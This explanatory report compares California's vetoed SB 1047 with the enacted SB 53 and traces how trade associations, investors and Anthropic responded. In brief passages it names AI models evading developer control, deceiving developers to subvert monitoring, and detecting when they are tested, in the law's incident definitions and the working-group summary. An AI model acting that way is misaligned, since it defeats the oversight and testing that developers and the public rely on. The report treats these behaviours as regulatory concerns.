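# How free-market analysts, venture investors and AI developers received California's SB 53

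## What SB 1047 and SB 53 asked of AI developers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that regulates developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, to follow what they have published, and to report serious incidents to the state. Exactly a year before the signing, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those that failed to do so.

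Both bills concern foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes. Both identify "frontier" models by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

### SB 1047

At the end of August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which applied to companies regardless of their revenue. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

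The duties all referred to "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with limited human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity were included too.

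SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

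SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 1 January 2026, and to publish a redacted copy of the findings. A California Assembly committee analysis gives 2028 as the starting year for audits, but that date comes from an earlier draft. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

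The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million floor, those penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sought damages, punitive damages and injunctions. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have followed a weak protocol exactly and still lost in court.

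The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would have revised the computing threshold each year, with the board's approval. The same agency would have written binding rules for the auditors, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of a database of AI legislation.

### The veto and the working group

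In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to determine which models it covered. He argued that these criteria measure size, and that smaller specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. A law aimed only at the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

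That last complaint is partly fair. The duties applied to a model regardless of its use, so a developer whose model only answered customer queries would still have needed a protocol and an audit. But both dealt only with critical harm, so neither would have examined the model's ordinary functions separately.

Newsom remained open to state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, he asked three academics to help supply this analysis: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment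 for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. A draft circulated in March 2025, and the final version followed in June after public comment, according to the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). The report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and based much of its case on how little the public could see of developers' practices. In one index, 14 major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about how people use their models.

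The group also described what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models could often detect that someone was testing them, which made reassuring test results harder to trust.

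Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful events. They were more forgiving of thresholds than Newsom had been, calling them "often imperfect but necessary", provided that officials could revise them. They also noted that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, which is a reason to revise the thresholds often.

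### Whom SB 53 binds

*Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a Senate analysis from the California Legislature, summarizes the amendments of 5 September 2025 that gave Wiener's second bill its present name and form. The Senate approved the final version eight days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), opens with findings that credit the working group with "sound principles", and several of these findings repeat the group's language almost word for word.

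SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A small frontier developer owned by a high-revenue group therefore counts as large, but a minority investor's revenue is not included.

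The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. It excludes the computing a finished model uses when it runs, although the working group had identified this as a main source of recent progress. SB 53 does not cover a startup that adapts another company's model unless the startup's own training reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas SB 1047 could have covered it at less than a third of that level. Published estimates of training compute put at least one model above 10^26 operations, contrary to some summaries of SB 53 that say none has crossed that level.

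Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold he had criticized a year earlier. The legislature partly acknowledged his objection in the law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. SB 53 also differs from SB 1047 in applying its heavier duties only to companies with higher revenue. Those duties are now mostly to document and publish information, so imposing them on the wrong companies does less harm.

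### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Nearly every duty depends on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

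- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Information available elsewhere only from a rival's chatbot would not be excluded. The law also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

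A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

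The list is narrow. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require an incident report, whereas SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If a model acting alone attacked a payment network and caused $300 million of losses but no injuries, the damage would fall short of $1 billion, and the developer would have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. Loss of control, however, becomes reportable with a single injury. The fourth item is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it leaves the developer to judge whether the deception showed "materially increased" risk.

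### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability levels at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

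SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the developer. It sets no maximum level of risk, and a framework can comply by explaining how the developer approaches outside evaluation without committing to much of it. Several developers already had voluntary frameworks, and the law adds a penalty for breaking them. The penalty gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less, which it can do at each annual review, though it must publicly justify any material change.

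Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the company's website, a means of contacting it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third parties took part, and other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that developers often issue with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

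SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. A large frontier developer must still send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

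All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

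SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Under SB 53, an engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

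### Penalties and federal standards

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. It applies to a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the company's own framework. Only large frontier developers are subject to the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the act sets no fine for neglecting them, although their employees can still sue over retaliation.

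SB 53 as enacted does not require independent audits from 2030 or set penalties of up to $10 million. Some descriptions of the bill include these provisions, which come from earlier drafts.

The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal standard, and then meets it, counts as complying with California's reporting rules. A federal standard cannot replace the framework or the transparency report. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides local rules on the same subject adopted in 2025 or later.

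| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; large fine-tunes of such models | Over 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training |
| Role of revenue | None | Heavier duties above $500 million a year |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage in two of four categories | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
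| Main obligation | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes, where an unreasonable risk remains | None |
| Shutdown capability | Mandatory | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; disclose any use of third parties |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
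| Changes to the threshold | State agency, with approval of a new board | Legislature, on a department's advice |

### One example

Two hypothetical companies each spend $120 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then release it. One had $50 million in revenue last year and no affiliates, while the other had $2 billion in revenue.

The company with $50 million in revenue must publish the basic transparency report, which its staff could write in an afternoon. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and tell its safety staff about their rights. It does not have to produce a framework, an account of its risk assessments or a summary of internal use.

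The company with $2 billion must do all of that and also have a framework, summarize its risk assessments in the transparency report, send the Office of Emergency Services its internal-use summaries and run the anonymous channel. If it skips a safeguard it promised in its framework, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its revenue. The publicity of a suit by the Attorney General may well deter it more than the fine, which is small for such a company.

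SB 1047 would have required both companies to have a protocol, a shutdown capability and an annual audit. Each would have faced a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation that caused harm.

### Reports due from 2027

Several official reports under SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. By the same date and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold of 10^26 operations stands until lawmakers amend it. A plan for CalCompute, a public computing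 cluster that appeared in both bills, is also due then, but only if the legislature has funded the work.

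## Trade associations and the amendments of September 2025

Most of the organized opposition to SB 53 came from trade associations, which lobby on behalf of many companies. An association can formally tell a legislative committee that it supports a bill, opposes it, or opposes it "unless amended", meaning that it might drop its opposition if the bill is changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published the registered positions when it heard the bill on 11 September 2025, the day before the Assembly's final vote.

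Five groups opposed the bill outright: Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group; the Consumer Technology Association (CTA); the Business Software Alliance (BSA); the Silicon Valley Leadership Group; and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. Four more opposed it unless amended: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association. Anthropic registered in support and was the only frontier developer to register a position. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI did not register one.

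The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments of 5 September. That warning applies to at least two of the outright opponents, CTA (2025) and BSA (2025). Their opposition letters date from 12 and 21 August, and both objected to mandatory audits, which lawmakers then removed. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote a joint letter about the September text, so it is better evidence of what industry still disliked in the final bill.

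### Which developers belonged to the associations

A developer can benefit from an association's lobbying without taking a public position. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53 and that the resistance came from lobbying groups.

BSA, which opposed SB 53 outright, listed its 40 members in a footnote to its letter. They included two leading developers, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft registered a position of its own. It is unknown whether they approved of the letter, and an association of that size can take positions that some members dislike.

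The evidence for the other associations is second-hand. According to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, CTA and Chamber of Progress had members like Amazon, Google and Meta. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, wrote that CCIA and Chamber of Progress had "some of those companies" as members. He had just discussed Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but did not specify which he meant. Anthropic was not a BSA member in August 2025, but these reports do not show whether it belonged to any of the other associations.

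### The joint letter

In their letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the recent amendments and described the changes they still wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed much of the letter.

The trade associations objected first to the revenue threshold. They argued that a law about dangerous models should depend on the model's risk rather than the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The governor's working group supported their point, having used the same example when it cautioned against company-level thresholds.

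But the associations misdescribed the bill. They wrote that it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. The amended text gave every frontier developer some duties and reserved only the heavier ones, and the fines, for large developers. Dropping the revenue threshold would have affected DeepSeek only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the associations offered no evidence that it had.

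The trade associations cited safety as a reason to cover smaller developers. They may also have had a commercial reason, since their largest members compete with companies that the threshold exempts. Venture investors wanted smaller developers left out. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Lima-Strong quotes, criticized the law overall but praised the provisions that took account of startups' needs.

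The associations also wanted the bill to state that a model's original developer has no duties for the model once an unaffiliated downstream company has substantially modified it. SB 53 contains no such statement. Most of its duties already concern only the developer's own releases, documents and promises, not harm from another company's version. Incident reporting is less clear, because a developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models once it discovers them, and a copy that another company has retrained may or may not count. Developers that release their models openly had good reason to ask for clarity on this.

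The associations wanted the bill to exempt sensitive information, such as trade secrets, from disclosure instead of letting developers redact it and justify each redaction. The practical difference is small, because developers have to justify a redaction only as far as they can without revealing the secret or compromising security. If they gave no justification, readers could not tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing test result.

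The associations also called it unnecessary to send the state a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, and feared that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. The three-month interval is only a default, and the bill requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Limiting staff access doesn't guarantee that the office can keep hackers out, so the security concern was fair. But the associations overreached when they claimed the working group's support. The passage they quoted advises care in disclosing "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", which a confidential summary of a risk assessment need not include.

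The trade associations called the whistleblower rules an unnecessary rewrite of state law for one industry, because existing law already protects employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe workplaces. The working group had identified a gap in that protection, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may create an obvious danger without breaking any law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by protecting employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The associations called this wording inherently subjective. But earlier in the same section of the letter, they had cited federal laws that cover reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety" as adequate protection.

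Their complaints about enforcement were stronger. They wrote that SB 53 imposes "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The $1 million is a maximum, but the penalty applies to any failure to publish a compliant document, even an immaterial one, so the associations had a reasonable case for limiting enforcement to serious lapses. They also worried that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The text resolves most of that concern, because the developer has to give only a "short and plain statement" of what happened and can amend its report later. BSA had raised a harder problem in August. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and BSA could not tell whether a suspicion was enough or the developer had to confirm it first. The final text leaves this unclear.

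Finally, the associations asked for a right to cure, which would give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. SB 53 has no such right. A grace period would suit a late or incomplete report, but not the release of a model without a promised safeguard, because the public would already have been exposed to the risk.

### The groups that opposed the bill outright

BSA argued that California should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than foundation models in general, since the same model might support critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe. That objection applies equally to the enacted law. Many of its other complaints concerned wording that lawmakers later changed. For example, the August version required a report whenever anyone gained unauthorized access to a model's weights. BSA pointed out that this would include an employee who briefly got access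 through a clerical error and altered nothing. It also objected to counting a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. The enacted text narrows both provisions.

Both associations devoted much of their criticism to audits. BSA argued that companies had few established ways to choose a competent AI auditor, that auditors had no uniform standards to apply, and that an audit might expose trade secrets or personal data. The first two points were fair descriptions of the field in 2025, but weaker arguments against a requirement that would not begin until 2030, a date lawmakers had chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow.

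CTA called audits a major concern and argued that regulation this broad should be left to the federal government. It also criticized "the arbitrary nature of measuring compute capability by cost". That objection fits SB 1047, which had a $100 million training-cost threshold, better than SB 53. The August version of SB 53 measured computing in operations and applied its dollar threshold to revenue.

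*How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a policy analyst for Chamber of Progress, who wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and creates "a compliance minefield without clear standards". The complaint about unclear standards has some force, because a developer that must describe its "approach" to ten subjects cannot easily know how much description will satisfy the Attorney General. The complaint about paperwork leaves out the duty to comply with the published framework. It is also odd coming from a group that had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, whose largest penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. According to IAPP, Chamber of Progress also described SB 53 as "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship, but the bill does not restrict what a developer may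 build or release, and it requires little of startups.

### What changed in the bill

Some of the provisions that industry defeated were only weeks old. At its hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the annual audits from 2030 and the $100 million revenue threshold, which was meant to protect smaller startups. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the additions despite renewed objections from technology companies.

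The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether to hold a bill back or send it to the full Assembly. It emerged in weaker form on 29 August, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, and lawmakers weakened it again on 5 September. They seem to have dropped the audits and the $100 million threshold in the first round, because Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published at the start of September, described both as changes of the previous week. The term "the September amendments" therefore loosely covers both rounds of changes.

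The table lists the associations' requests alongside the results. The three associations sent their joint letter after the amendments, so its requests show what they still wanted once lawmakers had made most of the concessions.

| Subject | Bill after the July hearing | Request | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | BSA and CTA: no mandatory audits | None |
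| Revenue threshold | $100 million; smaller developers exempt | Joint letter: judge the model, not the company's size | $500 million for heavier duties; basic duties for all frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | Joint letter: $1 million is still excessive | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Joint letter: rely on existing whistleblower law | Not protected |
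| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | BSA: harmless access should not count | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Joint letter: better protection for sensitive information | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Who can redefine the companies covered | Attorney General | None in the letters as published | Legislature |
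| Local rules on frontier developers | Unaffected | None in the letters as published | Overridden if adopted in 2025 or later |
| Right to cure | None | Joint letter: at least 60 days | None |

SB 53's whistleblower rules no longer protect contractors, including the outside specialists developers often hire to attack a model in search of weaknesses, if they report what they find. With audits also removed, the state depends heavily on a developer's own safety staff to learn that the company has broken its framework. Transformer described the result as more "trust" than "verify", a reference to the working group's motto.

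Some changes made the bill stricter for industry. In early July the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but by late August the number had fallen to 50, broadening the definition. The final amendments also imposed duties on frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue, which the July version had exempted entirely.

### Who obtained the changes

The best evidence that opposition caused the amendments comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included the end of the audits, the higher revenue threshold, the lower penalty, the removal of contractors and the preemption of local rules. This links the opposition to the amendments as a whole, but does not establish which group obtained which change or whether lawmakers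 would have made some of them anyway.

Several other parties took part. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Adam Billen, testifying for the bill, said the last round of changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to a CalMatters transcript. In the governor's signing statement (Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one, so his staff probably had more bargaining power than any association. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

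The evidence that the associations influenced the amendments is strongest for audits. Two of them had asked in writing for the audit requirement to be removed, lawmakers removed it within weeks, and the committee listed the removal among the concessions to opponents. It is less clear who asked for the revenue threshold. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that lawmakers reduced the duties of companies with revenue below $500 million partly at the technology industry's request, but CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to any threshold based on company size. The request presumably came from other companies or groups, perhaps on behalf of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which gained the most. The only evidence connecting the preemption of local rules to opposition is the committee's general statement.

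According to Transformer, companies lobbied against SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspaper articles, so much of the lobbying left no public record. They warned of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

The joint letter itself had no visible effect. LegiScan lists no amendment after 5 September. The committee approved the bill on 11 September by 12 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7. The legislature adopted none of the associations' remaining requests, including the right to cure and the exemption for models that others had modified.

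### The same associations on SB 1047

In 2024 the associations had opposed SB 1047 more openly and with fewer reservations. CalChamber (2024) led a coalition that registered outright opposition in March and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In CalChamber's August letter, the coalition objected that developers would be liable for harm caused by models that others had built from theirs, which it believed would end open releases of large models. By 6 September CalChamber was asking Newsom for a veto, partly because of the shutdown requirement and the rule that operators of computing clusters identify their customers. CCIA also asked for a veto, arguing that the bill held developers responsible for unforeseen uses instead of targeting the people who misused the models.

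SB 53 dropped SB 1047's customer checks, mandatory shutdown capability and liability for harm, and CalChamber moved from outright to conditional opposition. This is some evidence that its earlier objections were sincere. After the veto of SB 1047, CalChamber had called regulatory efforts on AI safety "critical" and said it expected work on new standards in 2025.

CalChamber's record on small developers is less consistent. In the 2025 letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet said their concern about small but risky developers was "consistent with our position in SB 1047". But in August 2024, CalChamber's coalition had complained that SB 1047's impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" to independent labs and academics. The two complaints are compatible in principle, since a law can miss some dangerous small developers and burden some harmless ones. However, Wiener could not have answered both by raising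 or lowering a revenue threshold.

The outright opponents of SB 53 had also opposed SB 1047, but their arguments changed. In a joint letter of 30 August 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and CTA (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that it would undermine innovation, hurt California's economy and weaken national security. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed another veto request that week, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, its policy director Todd O'Boyle dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies". A year later, the group's analyst criticized SB 53 for its paperwork. CTA, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group registered outright opposition to SB 53 even though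 lawmakers had removed most of what the industry had attacked in 2024.

### Requests for a veto

Lima-Strong reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress called on Newsom to veto SB 53. CCIA's public statement two days after passage, *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), was milder. In it, CCIA complained that the bill concentrated on large developers and overlooked companies that might make a model more dangerous by modifying it, but did not ask for a veto. In a letter of 12 August, a month before passage, CTA had called for a veto of SB 53 and four other bills if they reached Newsom "in their current form". By the time SB 53 reached him, it no longer contained the audits CTA had objected to most.

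The associations softened their tone after Newsom signed the law. The chief executive of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had opposed the bill outright, promised to keep working with the governor and legislative leaders, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. On 13 October, CCIA (2025) said it was still concerned about the combined effect of SB 53 and another new AI law on innovation. By then it was asking Newsom to veto two other bills, one of which would have restricted minors' access to chatbots.

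## Anthropic's endorsement and its critics

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the only frontier developer to register support for SB 53. It had been more hesitant about SB 1047 a year earlier. It first asked for extensive amendments, then told Newsom that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

### The two letters of 2024

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support SB 1047 only if lawmakers amended it. It objected most to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". The July text let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought the field was too young for that. It had written the industry's first such plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), less than a year before, and had found many ambiguities when it first applied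 the policy to a product launch. It saw a substantial risk that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, would prescribe the wrong precautions.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against developers that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

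Lawmakers accepted part of the list in August. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, they replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against harm with one to take "reasonable care", and Wiener said he believed the changes met Anthropic's "core concerns". On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill now stood about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the binding rules for auditors, the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm, and several smaller provisions. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

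SB 53 came closer to Anthropic's July proposal than SB 1047 ever did, with one large exception.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Up to the developer | Up to the developer, subject to reasonable care | Up to the developer |
| New state body | None | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Remove | Mandatory | None |
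| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Remove | Included | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Yes, if a poor plan contributed | Yes, for failure to take reasonable care | None |

The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic obtained these terms, because the trade associations and the governor's office also wanted a lighter law. But the missing liability matters because Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal. In its August letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency rules alone, "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. It also wanted harder incentives, such as stronger liability or insurance rules. SB 53 provides one such incentive by penalizing developers that violate their own frameworks, but a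 developer can avoid the penalty by writing a weak framework.

### The endorsement of September 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the final amendments. It said that frontier AI was best regulated by the federal government rather than by a patchwork of state rules, but it supported the state bill because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

Anthropic had already made this argument in August 2024, when it told Newsom that Congress would probably not act in time and that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. Its prediction about Congress held for at least the next 18 months. In a February 2026 review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that discussions of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Waiting for a uniform federal rule would therefore have meant having no rule in the meantime.

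Anthropic then praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, because "all these precise tests" would have become outdated. Both descriptions are harsher than Anthropic's assessment in August 2024, when it described the safety protocols in the amended SB 1047 as flexible policies whose details were up to each company. SB 1047 did contain some technical mandates, including the shutdown capability, and Anthropic had worried that auditors might become too prescriptive. But the version that reached Newsom did not specify which tests a developer had to run.

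Anthropic also welcomed the exemptions for startups and smaller companies in its endorsement, because it considered them less likely to build dangerous models. Amodei also gave KQED a more tactical reason: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

Anthropic suggested that lawmakers later strengthen the law by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, letting regulators update the rules, and watching whether the computing threshold missed some powerful models. Its suggestions did not include liability, the core of its 2024 proposal.

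### Why a company that discloses wants its rivals to disclose

Finally, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". It wrote that without the law, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete.

To illustrate that pressure with invented figures, suppose two companies sell similar models, and publishing risk assessments costs a company $2 million a year in staff time. If only one publishes, customers see its unflattering test results but not its rival's, and it loses $3 million of business to the rival.

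- If neither publishes, neither gains nor loses.
- If only one publishes, it loses $5 million and its rival gains $3 million.
- If both publish, each loses $2 million.

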